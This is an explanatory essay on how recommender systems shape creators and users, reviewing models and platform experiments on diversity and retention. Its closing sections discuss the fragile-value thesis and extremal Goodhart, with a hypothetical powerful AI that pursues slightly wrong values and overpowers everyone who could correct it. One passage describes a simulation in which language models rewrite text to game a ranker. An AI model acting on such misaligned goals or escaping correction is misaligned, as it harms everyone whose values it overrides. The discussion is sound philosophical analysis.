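When creators all cluster on one genre, they still serve the smaller audience, because that genre maximises the product of the values that users get from it. If seven users want romance and three want action, each unit of quality contains 0.84 units of romance and 0.55 of action. A film with no action would be worth nothing to the three action fans, which would make the product zero.

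Specialisation isn't always better for viewers either. When β is 4, the formulas give each viewer an average value of 0.67 from the film they receive. If both creators had to make half-and-half films, they would compete harder on quality, and the average would be 0.75. Jagadeesan and colleagues mention that weaker competition might lower quality, but leave the effect on users to later work.

The threshold also depends on how similar the audiences are. If s is the cosine similarity between their tastes, creators specialise when β exceeds

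2 / (1 − s)

This value is 2 for unrelated tastes, 4 when s is 0.5 and 10 when s is 0.8. Using MovieLens ratings from 943 people, Jagadeesan and colleagues found that specialisation generally became more likely as the recommender used more dimensions to describe taste. With few dimensions, the recommender distinguishes less between audiences, so creators gain less by serving them separately. More precise prediction can therefore increase the variety of what creators make, just as it spread viewing over more titles at Netflix.

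The model assumes that recommendations are perfect, that users always follow them, and that all creators face the same costs. Under other assumptions, creators crowd into popular genres. In the simulations in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (2023), competing creators made more drama, the most popular genre, than the ideal mix contained. The excess shrank when creators experimented more.

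### Better matching and less content

Creators also decide how much to make. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) assumes that creators stay in their own niche and choose only how often to publish. In its model, the platform divides each user's attention among creators according to how well their content matches the user and how much they have published.

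Suppose there are two creators and two users, each user prefers a different creator, and each unit of content costs 1. Let m be the share of a user's attention that goes to the preferred creator when both publish equally. In equilibrium, each creator publishes

2m(1 − m)

With random matching, m is 0.5 and each creator publishes 0.5 units. If better matching raises m to 0.9, each publishes 0.18 units, or 64% less. Users get more of what they prefer today, but creators have less reason to publish because their own audience is nearly guaranteed and the other is almost out of reach. The seven researchers, four of whom worked at Meta, recommend matching some users less closely to keep creators productive.

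Popularity rankings also discourage creators by giving many of them no audience. In a simulated social network, *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) found that more than two-thirds of creators were never recommended under popularity ranking. Collaborative filtering distributed recommendations much more evenly.

### Experiments on short-video platforms

*Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* (Hu, Huang and Zhang) analyses two randomised experiments from 2022 on a large Asian short-video platform. Both concerned small creators, those with fewer than 1,000 followers, who made up about 99% of creators.

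In the first experiment, which ran for eleven days in December, the platform removed half of small creators' videos from the candidate pool for 4.5 million viewers and left the pool unchanged for 9.1 million others. Average watch time rose by 0.33%. Small creators' videos were less engaging on average. People watched at least 90% of the video in 15.70% of views, compared with 36.02% for other creators' videos.

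The most active viewers, 1.8% of the total, accounted for 42% of watch time. The removal reduced their watch time by roughly 0.1% and the number of categories they watched by about 0.2%. Their response differed significantly from that of other viewers, although the reported standard errors suggest that the fall in their watch time could be due to chance.

An engagement objective would thus favour removing these videos, at least over eleven days. It is less certain how much variety the platform would lose. Hu and colleagues found that the average small creator covered a wider range of topics than other creators did (an HHI of 0.10 compared with 0.15). But this measures variety within each creator's output, which, as with listeners, can differ from variety across the platform.

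In the second experiment, the platform ranked the videos of 480,048 small creators more prominently for two weeks in March and left the ranking unchanged for another 480,353. The promoted creators received 265.65% more exposure and uploaded 5.87% more videos. Like and comment rates did not change significantly, which suggests that the quality of the videos did not fall.

This is good evidence that creators respond to exposure, but the response was small for such a large boost. It might grow if creators had time to invest in equipment or give up other work. But a platform can't promote everyone, because viewers' attention is limited and promoting one creator mostly takes it from others.

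Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, tested whether watching popular creators affects people's own output. For eight days in January 2021, a video platform hid a random 15% of its most popular creators from a tenth of its users. The researchers compared 50,118 of these users with 49,882 controls, all of whom had recently watched and uploaded videos. The creators recommended to the treatment group had about a quarter fewer followers. Users in that group spent 1.34% less time watching and uploaded 2.71% more videos than the controls.

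The treatment changed what these people watched rather than the reward for their own videos, so it does not test the incentive in the equilibrium models. They may have uploaded more because they spent less time watching, or because seeing lesser-known creators made success seem more achievable. Zeng and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

Both teams counted uploads and measured engagement with them, but neither measured whether the new videos were more similar to each other or more varied. Short tests are also poorly suited to studying creators. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025), about a system at the short-video platform Kwai, notes that creators' activity rises so gradually that a single experiment rarely detects the increase.

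### How newsrooms responded to ranking changes

Changes to a whole platform give creators a stronger reason to adapt, though they leave researchers without a randomised control group. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) compared print and online headlines for the same articles in eleven major US newspapers. The online headlines were more partisan and more negative. In July 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its algorithm to show less political content. The slant of online headlines immediately moved closer to that of print, but the difference in emotional tone remained.

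Comparing two headlines for the same article rules out changes in the news as an explanation. Shen used a statistical model of readers, newspapers and the algorithm to estimate that Facebook could eliminate about 90% of the added slant by changing how it ranks posts. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but the shift after the announcement is direct evidence that editors adapt to a ranking.

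Newsrooms on Instagram took longer to respond. For *The impact of recommender system changes on production and consumption of news*, Bauer and Soulié (2025) collected 23,283 posts by French news outlets from before and after Instagram began promoting video in May 2022. Engagement with video posts rose by 45% relative to picture posts, and outlets increased the share of posts with video by an average of 5%. A later version, *The impact of recommender systems on production and consumption of news* (Soulié and Bauer, 2025), reports a 4% increase. Most of the increase came after Instagram had promised, in response to protests, to reconsider the change. Outlets may have needed time to learn, but a general fashion for short video could also explain the late increase.

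Both studies concern the style or format of news. Newsrooms can write plainer headlines or film more videos while covering the same range of subjects, so neither result shows that their coverage became less varied.

### Whether music and text have become more alike

Music has decades of chart data but no experiments on ranking. Wohlrabe and Wolf (2026), in *The Sound of Streaming*, compared eight acoustic features, such as loudness and danceability, in US and German hits from 1977 to 2025. Since the mid-2010s, the two charts have increasingly moved together, partly because they share more songs and partly because songs that charted in only one country have also converged. This coincides with the rise of streaming, but streaming brought a worldwide catalogue and simultaneous releases as well as recommendations, and any of these could have contributed.

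*Does digitization lead to the homogenization of cultural content?* (2022) found a different pattern in the charts of ten countries between 1990 and 2015. Acoustic diversity fell in the iTunes and YouTube periods, then rose significantly once streaming services such as Spotify arrived. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the data overlap for only a short part of the streaming era, and two national charts can change in similar ways while each contains a wide range of songs.

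Some changes in music that look like effects of streaming began before it. *Catering to the impatient digital listener* examined features such as tempo, song length and the time before the singing starts in top-ten hits from 1986 to 2020. Songs were already becoming faster and more compressed before streaming, and that trend mostly just continued.

Payment rules and ownership can also change music even when ranking stays the same. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite research in which artists changed the length and structure of songs in response to both Spotify's algorithm and its payment system. Kullick and Petry (2025) link musical sameness to the financial logic of streaming companies. None of these music studies isolates the effect of ranking, which would require changing the ranking while keeping payments, production tools and the catalogue the same.

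AI-generated content raises the same problem. A tool that makes videos almost free to produce will fill feeds with similar videos under many rankings, including a purely chronological one. Ranking matters most if producers use the tool to target what the ranking measures. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes a system that shows each new video to a few viewers and promotes the videos that do well. Producers can improve their trial results by optimising the cover and the first three seconds, without improving the rest of the video. In a toy model where the supply of new videos triples and all the additions barely pass the trial, good content falls to about 7% of the top pool. This figure illustrates a risk and is not a measurement of any real platform.

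*CHASE* (2026) simulated the equivalent for text. One language model ranked documents, a second repeatedly rewrote them to rank higher, and a third rated their quality. Over many rounds, the features that raised a document's rank became worse predictors of its rated quality in six subject areas. Control runs with arbitrary rewriting helped separate the effect of the ranking from that of the rewriting model. The other effects varied greatly between subjects, and human writers may adapt differently.

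There is good causal evidence that creators respond to exposure, and reasonable evidence that newsrooms adjust their style to a ranking. There is little causal evidence that recommenders have made content itself more alike.

### Restoring a ranking and restoring its creators

A platform can restore an old ranking formula in minutes, but the recommendations may take longer to recover because the system has learned from behaviour in the meantime. In the bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues studied, such effects lasted for weeks. Creators who are still working can also change back quickly, as newspapers did when their online headlines became more like print headlines.

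Creators who leave are hard to replace. Suppose 60 folk musicians on a music service each need 1,000 plays a month to keep recording, and folk gets 60,000 plays a month. A new ranking cuts this to 20,000, and eventually 40 of the musicians quit and find other work. When the service restores the old ranking, the remaining 20 get 3,000 plays each. That may attract newcomers, but they will need time to learn the craft and find listeners. If all 60 had left, the service could still recommend their old recordings, but there would be no new folk songs to recommend.

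*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a similar feedback loop in an example with three creators. Creators who get too little exposure may leave and stop making content, and under the ordinary ranking two of the three are likely to do so. Guaranteeing every creator a minimum level of exposure keeps them, though it somewhat reduces users' immediate satisfaction. The guarantee has to start before creators leave, whereas in the earlier two-genre example a reserved share of exposure could revive action films at any time, because there were still action films to show.

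Some evidence suggests that departures have lasting effects. Hu and colleagues cite a study of the streaming site Twitch by Qian and Xie, in which a star's exit reduced other creators' effort for several months. Evidence that a ranking has driven out a whole kind of creator is much weaker. *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?* cites a report that the number of Australian artists among the 10,000 most streamed in Australia fell by 30% between 2021 and 2024. The researchers found no evidence that AI was "killing" Australian music, but found that algorithms perpetuated conditions that made it difficult for less established artists. The 30% figure measures popularity, and an artist who drops out of the top 10,000 may still be making records.

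## What users and platforms gain when diversity is put back

Platforms can estimate the effect of leaving out diversity by restoring it for some users and comparing them with the rest. If people with a more varied feed return more often, the ordinary feed was reducing visits. Most of these tests give only a partial estimate, because large platforms already allow for some variety and the tests add a little more. A few tests instead remove the allowance that platforms already make.

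### Removing variety from a feed

Pinterest, a site where people save images called Pins, ran such a test on its home feed. The early stages of its recommender mostly predict immediate actions such as saves, and a final stage re-ranks the results for variety. From 2021 that stage used a determinantal point process (DPP), which favours sets of good but dissimilar items. In early 2025 engineers replaced the DPP with sliding spectrum decomposition (SSD), which lowers a Pin's score if the Pins just above it cover the same themes.

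*Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when engineers removed the feed's diversity stage. Users saved more Pins on the first day, but by the second week they saved fewer than users with the ordinary feed, and their sessions were shorter. When the engineers removed the DPP specifically, a measure of time spent fell by more than 2% after the first week.

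Removing variety first increased saves, which the early stages predict, but eventually reduced them. He and his colleagues add that people who see less varied content also produce less varied data, which pushes the recommender to show even less variety. Their post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

In *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) argued that the usual rules of thumb poorly modeled how much variety people want. They re-ranked YouTube's home page for diversity with a determinantal point process and found that engagement rose in both the short and the long term.

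*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the YouTube test ran for more than four months and increased the number of users who watched at least one video a day. The increase grew as the test went on. The paper came out of a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities.

### A gain of 0.069%

The Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou published a more precise estimate. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aimed to recover interests that the feedback loop had hidden. With a small fixed probability, the platform inserts a randomly chosen video at a random position in a user's feed, so responses to these videos do not depend on what the recommender expected the user to like.

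One model trains on the ordinary data and a second on the responses to random videos. Because random videos are rare, the second model also learns from the first, but only where the first predicts better. The second model then ranks the videos.

The researchers tested the system on 10% of traffic. They first gave both groups the same recommender for a week to check that the groups were comparable, then ran what they call a long-term comparison.

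| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daily active users | +0.069% | 0.01% to 0.13% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.029% | 0.005% to 0.055% |
| Categories in which a user showed a definite interest over a week | +0.097% | 0.01% to 0.18% |
| Concentration of categories within a session | −0.083% | −0.15% to −0.02% |
| Videos watched to the end | +0.277% | 0.11% to 0.45% |
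| Watch time | +0.075% | −0.06% to 0.20% |

Kuaishou has more than 400 million daily users, so a gain of 0.069% would be about 280,000 more people a day, with a plausible range of 40,000 to 520,000. That matters to a company, but it is a tiny change in the average person's behaviour. The change in diversity was also tiny. If users had ten definite interests on average, a 0.097% increase would add about one interest for every hundred users.

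The test does not show how much retention would rise if diversity rose substantially. It also cannot separate the effect of variety on retention from the effect of better prediction. People finished more videos, so they may have returned because the new model predicted their tastes better.

Another Kuaishou test suggests that gains of this size do not require a diversity method. *SWIM* (2026) replaced the model that chooses the best of about 70 candidate lists, but did not aim to increase diversity. Over seven days, the same retention measure rose by 0.048% and time in the app rose by 0.351%.

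### When variety costs likes and comments

Diversity methods do not always increase engagement. In *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues tried three methods on a short-video platform with over 100 million daily users, each at two stages of the recommender. The tests involved over ten million users and lasted 3 to 13 days.

The first method was exploration. At the fine ranking stage, where hundreds of videos remain, the system sometimes lowered the weight of a category the user had watched heavily and sometimes raised the weight of an unfamiliar one they seemed likely to enjoy.

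The second method corrected for the popularity of whole categories by dividing a video's predicted score by the average response to videos in its category. Suppose a film clip has a 50% chance of holding a certain viewer's attention, and film clips average 45%. A gardening video has a 30% chance, and gardening videos average 20%. The adjusted scores are 1.11 and 1.50, so the gardening video ranks first. The third method applied SSD to windows of ten videos.

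| Method and stage | Repetition among nearby videos | Categories seen during the test | Likes | Comments | Average time on platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, candidate selection | −1.091% | +1.272% | −0.154% | −0.001% | −0.026% |
| Exploration, fine ranking | −1.610% | +0.765% | −0.007% | +0.173% | −0.017% |
| Category correction, coarse ranking | −0.861% | +2.759% | −1.072% | −1.299% | +0.100% |
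| Category correction, fine ranking | −3.338% | +3.360% | +0.423% | −0.429% | +0.141% |
| SSD, fine ranking | −4.645% | −0.181% | +0.732% | −0.819% | +0.016% |
| SSD, re-ranking | −2.309% | −0.059% | +0.423% | −0.255% | +0.077% |

All six versions reduced repetition, but comments fell in five and likes in three. Average time on the platform rose in four and fell slightly in two. Li and colleagues report no margins of error, so some of the smallest changes may be noise.

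SSD reduced repetition the most at the fine ranking stage, but people saw slightly fewer categories over the whole test. A re-ranker can spread the same few categories more evenly through a feed without adding new ones. The category correction widened the range far more, and at the fine ranking stage it also produced the largest gain in time on the platform.

Exploration at the fine ranking stage gave some evidence of serendipity. The number of unfamiliar categories people saw rose by 0.278%, and the number they also engaged with, for example by liking a video or watching it for long enough, rose by 0.312%.

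The pass Culture test in France shows the trade-off more clearly, since a determinantal point process (DPP) made the recommendations more varied and clicks fell. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the test as part of an effort to broaden young people's cultural habits. An organisation with that aim may accept losing some clicks, though a company that judged the test by clicks would have rejected the change.

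In news, a two-week test had the opposite result. *Enhancing diversity in news recommendations increases click-through rates* (2026) compared three ways of diversifying the lists of a large news recommender. The method that measured similarity with BERT, a language model that represents a text's meaning, made the lists more varied and increased the share of recommendations that people clicked. In a follow-up study, users also rated its recommendations more relevant.

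The news platform and pass Culture differ in content, users and methods, so it is hard to say why their results diverged. The amount of diversity may also matter. Li and colleagues compared ten-video windows that had similar predicted relevance. People tended to watch longer when a window covered more categories, but very high variety sometimes went with less watching. Reader satisfaction in Ziegler's book survey also peaked at a moderate level of diversification.

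*Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage* reports a behavioural study of exploration with over 600 people. Mixing some uncertain items into the recommendations had little effect on short-term satisfaction, and the response to further exploration was not proportional to the amount. This supports adding a little exploration, as Kuaishou does with its random videos, but not an unlimited amount.

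Larger increases in novelty have also accompanied small gains in retention. The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that, in a test of a new shopping recommender, a novelty measure rose 11.46% on item recommendations and 4.49% in the feed, while retention over 14 and 30 days rose only 0.04% and 0.05%. The whole recommender had changed, and clicks and sales also rose, so the added novelty may not have caused even these small retention gains.

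### Why the benefit can arrive late

Total engagement is the number of visits multiplied by the average engagement per visit, and a change to the feed can affect one sooner than the other. Someone who sees more of their favourite subject may save more items the same day. If the feed begins to bore them, it may be weeks before they visit less often.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing variety immediately raises saves per visit by 2%, but visits then fall towards a level 6% below the original, closing half the remaining gap each month.

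| Time since variety was removed | Visits | Total saves |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | +2.0% |
| One week | −0.9% | +1.1% |
| Two weeks | −1.7% | +0.3% |
| One month | −3.0% | −1.1% |
| Four months | −5.6% | −3.7% |

A two-week test of this change would favour the repetitive feed. Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. The effect at Pinterest changed sign sooner than in this example, by the second week, so a two-week test could have caught it if the engineers looked at the trend as well as the total.

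Workshop participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes around a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size along a simple exponential curve, a one-week test captures about 15% of it and a four-month test about 94%. This would explain why YouTube's gain in daily viewers kept growing.

Retraining can add to the delay, because the recommender needs time to learn from the interests a varied feed reveals. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024), a paper by Google researchers, argues that focusing too much on short-term engagement prevents users from exploring diverse interests and eventually harms their experience.

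Engineers at Instagram described the same trade-off in Meta's *Instagram diversified notifications* (2020). In one imaginary system, each choice makes the same choice more likely next time, which engages people heavily at first but later bores them. Another constantly rebalances subjects, which preserves variety but attracts little immediate engagement. The engineers recommended a middle course and expected it to have minor short-term drawbacks. Because this was an argument for a design, the live tests by Pinterest and YouTube are stronger evidence.

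### Reversals are rare, and most concern quality

The short-run and long-run effects of a change to a platform usually point in the same direction. Participants in the workshop largely agreed on this, and they suspected that published research overstates how often effects reverse because reversals are interesting. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft researchers could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

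These comparisons can detect only reversals that happen within the period studied. A change that takes a year to do harm would count as a consistent success in a two-month comparison.

Facebook ran one test long enough to see the effect on user activity reverse. It gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer terms for content quality. The most important of the removed terms had reduced clickbait and pages built mainly to carry ads. After one month, the group was more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users.

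Sigerson and colleagues also report the reverse pattern at YouTube, which demoted videos it considered "trashy" or similar to tabloid stories. Three weeks after the change, people were watching 0.5% less, but by three months they were watching more than a group without it. Facebook also found that when it sent people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on Facebook at first but more a year later.

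In an experiment on the search engine Bing, engineers deliberately made results less relevant. People put more effort into refining their searches for the same task, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Anyone counting searches over a few days could have mistaken the extra effort for success.

All of these tests concern quality or relevance, which are properties of each item, while diversity is a property of the list. A feed can have either quality or variety without the other. For example, ten excellent articles about one election make a high-quality feed with little variety.

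Pinterest now handles both in its final stage, which can make them harder to tell apart. Since mid-2025 it has penalised a Pin with elevated quality risk if other such Pins appear shortly before it. Each earlier risky Pin adds 1/d to the penalty, where d is the number of places between the two. Risky Pins one and four places above, for example, give a penalty of 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. The penalty applies even when the Pins are about unrelated subjects.

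The quality tests therefore support the explanation of the time pattern, but they do not show that diversity follows the same pattern. Direct evidence for diversity comes mainly from Pinterest's removal test, where the effect changed sign, and YouTube's DPP test, where a positive effect grew.

### Retention as a corrective signal

If boredom eventually makes people leave, a platform could reward its recommender for retention. This would also reward variety to the extent that it brings people back, even if the engineers never defined or measured variety.

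Retention is a weak training signal. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper on Pinterest, notes that data on return visits are sparse and delayed, and that a recommendation is only partly responsible for any particular return. If someone sees 300 Pins in a week and comes back the next week, the system has a single positive result to divide among all 300.

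Engineers therefore look for earlier signs. In *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), Pinterest added predictions of revisits to the ranking of related Pins. A two-month test in 2025 had about 12 million users in each group. Measures based on clicks during revisits rose by 0.95% to 1.42%, and the gain was larger over seven days than within the same day.

*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a podcast recommender that optimizes for listeners' activity over 60 days. It updates its estimates for new shows as partial results arrive, rather than waiting the full 60 days. In a live test, it recommended recent releases as often as before, but more of those recommendations went to shows that people kept listening to.

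Neither test shows that optimizing for later use makes what people consume more varied. A person might listen to only one podcast for 60 days, and this would count as a success for the recommender.

The Pinterest study on return visits looked for behaviour that preceded a lasting rise in activity among people who rarely used the site. Shallow engagement with many subjects at first seemed to be positively associated with later activity, but the association became negative once the researchers adjusted for how many Pins people had seen. Deeper engagement with diverse content had a positive association with or without this adjustment.

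The reversal makes sense because people who scroll more will come across more subjects even if variety does nothing for them. This also gives reason to doubt a correlation that Zhang and colleagues use to motivate their system at Kuaishou, where users with more interests have higher retention. Heavy users may have more chances to show an interest. Even the stronger Pinterest result is a prediction from observed behaviour, so it does not prove that deep, varied use caused people to return.

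### What staying does not reveal

Retention measures whether people come back, but not how much they gain from a visit. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) uses a model to show how large the difference could be.

On each visit, a user sees two items and chooses one of them or neither. A popular item has a base value of 1 to everyone. A niche item is worth −1 to most people but a great deal to a small fraction p of users:

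Value to a fan = (1 − p) / p

If one user in a hundred is a fan, the niche item is worth 99 to that user and −1 to everyone else, so its average value is 0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0. Random variation in taste also affects each choice, so users sometimes pick neither item even when both are popular.

When p is small enough, always showing two popular items gives the most engagement. With a base value of 1, users choose something on

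2e / (1 + 2e) = 84%

of visits, and the average benefit per visit is ln(1 + 2e) = 1.86. The alternative starts with one popular item and one niche item and watches what the user chooses. It returns to two popular items if the evidence suggests that the user isn't a fan.

Besbes and colleagues calculate the effect of this exploration for platforms that value future visits to different degrees. A discount factor of 0.99 means each visit counts 99% as much as the one before.

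| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in users' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the current visit counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform that gave up 0.12% of its engagement would raise the average benefit by more than half. Engagement is limited because a user can choose only one item per visit, but there is no limit on how much that item can benefit them. If 1% of users are fans who each find a niche item worth 99 to them, total engagement would rise by less than 0.2%, even if they went from choosing something on 84% of visits to choosing something on every visit. But they would add about 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 to the average benefit, roughly half of 1.86.

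The 53% figure depends heavily on this assumption about fans. As fans become rarer in the model, the value to each of them rises just enough to keep their total benefit almost the same. Few real recommendations are worth 99 times as much as a popular one. Further simulations covered a wider range of niche values and platforms that did not know those values in advance. Exploration still often gave users much more benefit with little loss of engagement.

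The model illustrates what platform data can miss, but it does not estimate what real users have lost. A 0.12% change in engagement is similar in size to the effects in Kuaishou's tests, so a small measured effect does not prove that a change matters little to users, or that it matters a lot. Finding out would require measuring the benefit separately, for example by asking users.

Retention also doesn't measure whether people who stay become worse off. The people surveyed about X were still using it, even though the survey found that its algorithm favoured posts that conflicted with their values.

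### A sleep campaign that increased late-night use

The short-video platform that urged people to go to bed shows what can happen when a company adds a new aim from outside and leaves the recommender's objective unchanged. The platform recruited 28 celebrities to record the reminders, and the test ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the only change to the ranking was

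Score = usual score + bonus for a reminder video

The bonus applied between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped once a reminder appeared in a user's feed. It therefore affected at most one video per person, while the average user receives about 400 a day. The usual score did not reward sleep or penalize late-night viewing.

About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. The reported 14.75% rise in late-night use is an average over everyone in the treatment group, including those who never received a reminder. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who received a reminder because of the campaign.

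After the bonus ended, the treatment group's late-night use stayed above the control group's for all eight weeks of tracking, and was still 3.6% higher in the last week. Total use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was no longer detectable.

The feed also changed over those eight weeks. Compared with the control group, games took a 3.9% larger share of recommendations, and anime and comics a 2.5% larger share. Books took a 2.4% smaller share, and current affairs a 1.3% smaller share. This fits Luo and colleagues' explanation that the system had learned from people's responses to the reminders.

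One possible explanation is that the celebrities simply advertised related content. The categories that gained most in recommendations tended to be those that celebrity fans already watched. But people became more likely to watch recommended videos across almost all categories, with no clear link to celebrity content. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same. This fits a change in the recommender better than a general increase in enthusiasm for the app.

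The increase in use is much better established than the reason for it. Games gained much more than celebrity entertainment itself, whose share rose by only 0.6% after the campaign. The researchers also point to larger effects among people who had previously received moderate amounts of celebrity content, but the differences between exposure groups are small relative to their margins of error.

The experiment shows that engagement would have been a misleading measure of the campaign's success, but not that users were worse off, because nobody measured whether they slept less or regretted the extra viewing. A platform that wanted less viewing at 3 a.m. could instead give watch time at that hour less weight in its ranking, so that keeping people awake would do less to raise a video's score.

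## The argument that human value is fragile

The fragility thesis concerns an AI so powerful that people could not correct it as they can a recommender system, where a platform can change the ranking weights if it dislikes their effects and users can leave a feed they dislike. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the thesis in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail, including the standards people use to revise that morality.

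His first example is a mind with almost all human values except boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. This mind finds one highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach.

Accuracy-only recommenders lack the same thing. They give a tenth Hesse novel full credit even when the other nine recommendations are also Hesse novels. An AI that scored each moment separately and added up the scores would likewise get the highest total by making every moment a copy of the best one. An experience 99.9% as good would never occur, because replacing it with the best would always raise the total slightly.

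Yudkowsky gives two more examples. One mind has the right feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It constantly feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either. Another makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether the second case is possible.

He also limits the claim to some dimensions of value. Losing any one of these would ruin the future, but "not every single blow will shatter all value". A future without the taste of coffee would presumably be only slightly poorer. The essay offers no test for telling which losses would be ruinous and which minor, so anyone who applies the thesis to a particular dimension has to argue separately that losing it would ruin the future.

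Yudkowsky would welcome a future unlike the present, even a galaxy of strange beings with pursuits he could never understand. But he claims that an AI without human values would produce something much duller.

### Five premises

Yudkowsky writes that the essay depends on about three-quarters of his earlier posts, but he doesn't list its premises. The argument needs at least these five premises.

| Premise | What follows if it is false |
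|---|---|
| Several dimensions of value matter | An AI with one simple goal could get everything important right |
| At least one of them has no substitute | More of the other goods could make up for the loss |
| The optimiser is extremely strong | Some of the omitted dimension survives because the optimiser never finds, or can't reach, the extreme |
| It controls nearly everything | Value survives wherever the optimiser has no control |
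| Nothing later restores what was lost | The loss is temporary |

Few people would dispute that several things matter. Arbital's *Complexity of value* points to the philosopher William Frankena's long list of goods, which includes adventure and novelty. Many of these goods seem to have no simple definition that a programmer could write down.

The size of the loss depends mainly on whether other goods can substitute for the missing one. Suppose the future has room for a billion experiences, each worth 1 when it is new, and an experience loses a tenth of its remaining value each time it is repeated. The AI counts a billion replays as worth a billion. By human standards, they are worth

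1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

so 99.999999% of the possible value is gone. If repeats never fell below 0.3, the loss would be about 70%. Someone who enjoyed the millionth replay as much as the first would see no loss at all.

How much of the world ends up like this depends on how strongly the AI optimises and how much it controls. A weaker optimiser might leave some variety because it had not found the single best experience. If the AI controlled only a tenth of all resources and left the rest alone, at least nine-tenths of the potential value would remain, provided that value adds up across regions.

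In Yudkowsky's view, valuable things exist because someone who values them acts to create them. If an AI without boredom has replaced or overpowered everyone who has it, the loss is permanent because there is "nothing left to want to bring it back". The minds inside the loop would not complain either, since they don't get bored.

If all five premises hold, the thesis predicts a nearly total and irreversible loss of value. It is less definite about how that loss would unfold. Yudkowsky's statement that value "shatters" describes what happens to the worth of the future if someone removes a dimension from the goals that shape it, not how quickly the world would change.

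### Why extreme optimisation matters

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the thesis in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He observes that readers of Yudkowsky easily draw a broader lesson, that extreme optimisation for even slightly wrong values tends to produce worthless results. Yudkowsky has sometimes suggested this himself. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky imagines an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and argues that as someone mutated it, the value of what an AI created from it would fall rapidly.

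The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has found is extremal Goodhart, a variant of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Suppose an AI's values agree with human values about ordinary situations. A weak optimiser chooses among ordinary options, so its choices are good by both standards. A very strong optimiser searches a far larger space, including arrangements of matter unlike anything people have evaluated, where the two sets of values may no longer agree. If they are completely unrelated there, the best outcome by the AI's standard should be about as good by ours as a random arrangement of matter.

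Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line a passenger takes. Beyond West Oakland, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. In the same way, most moral systems agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but they recommend very different things in extreme cases.

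Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. The argument also describes a different failure from the boredom example. In that example, the replayed experience is excellent the first time, so the AI is right about what makes a good moment and wrong only about how moments add up. Under extremal Goodhart, the outcome would contain no good moments except by luck. The boredom example is easier to assess because it depends on one identifiable omission rather than a general claim about small errors.

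### People with slightly different values

The extremal Goodhart argument applies to humans as well as AI. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences inside a simulation. If they still felt that way after careful reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard a future optimised for their values would be about as worthless as one filled with paperclips, his usual example of a pointless AI goal.

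The same problem arises between people with very similar views. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which state of mind is most pleasurable, and each might then see little value in the other's ideal universe.

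A person who took the argument to its limit would have to distrust everyone else, and even their own future self, whose values might shift slightly after reading a book. One could avoid this conclusion by assuming that people would converge on much the same values if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks many people, given such power, would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. If so, something must limit the damage from small differences in values, and it might also limit the damage from some AIs. For example, people's selfish desires might be satisfied with a small share of the universe, which would leave the rest for more generous aims. Carlsmith asks whether developers could build AIs whose desires could be satisfied in the same way.

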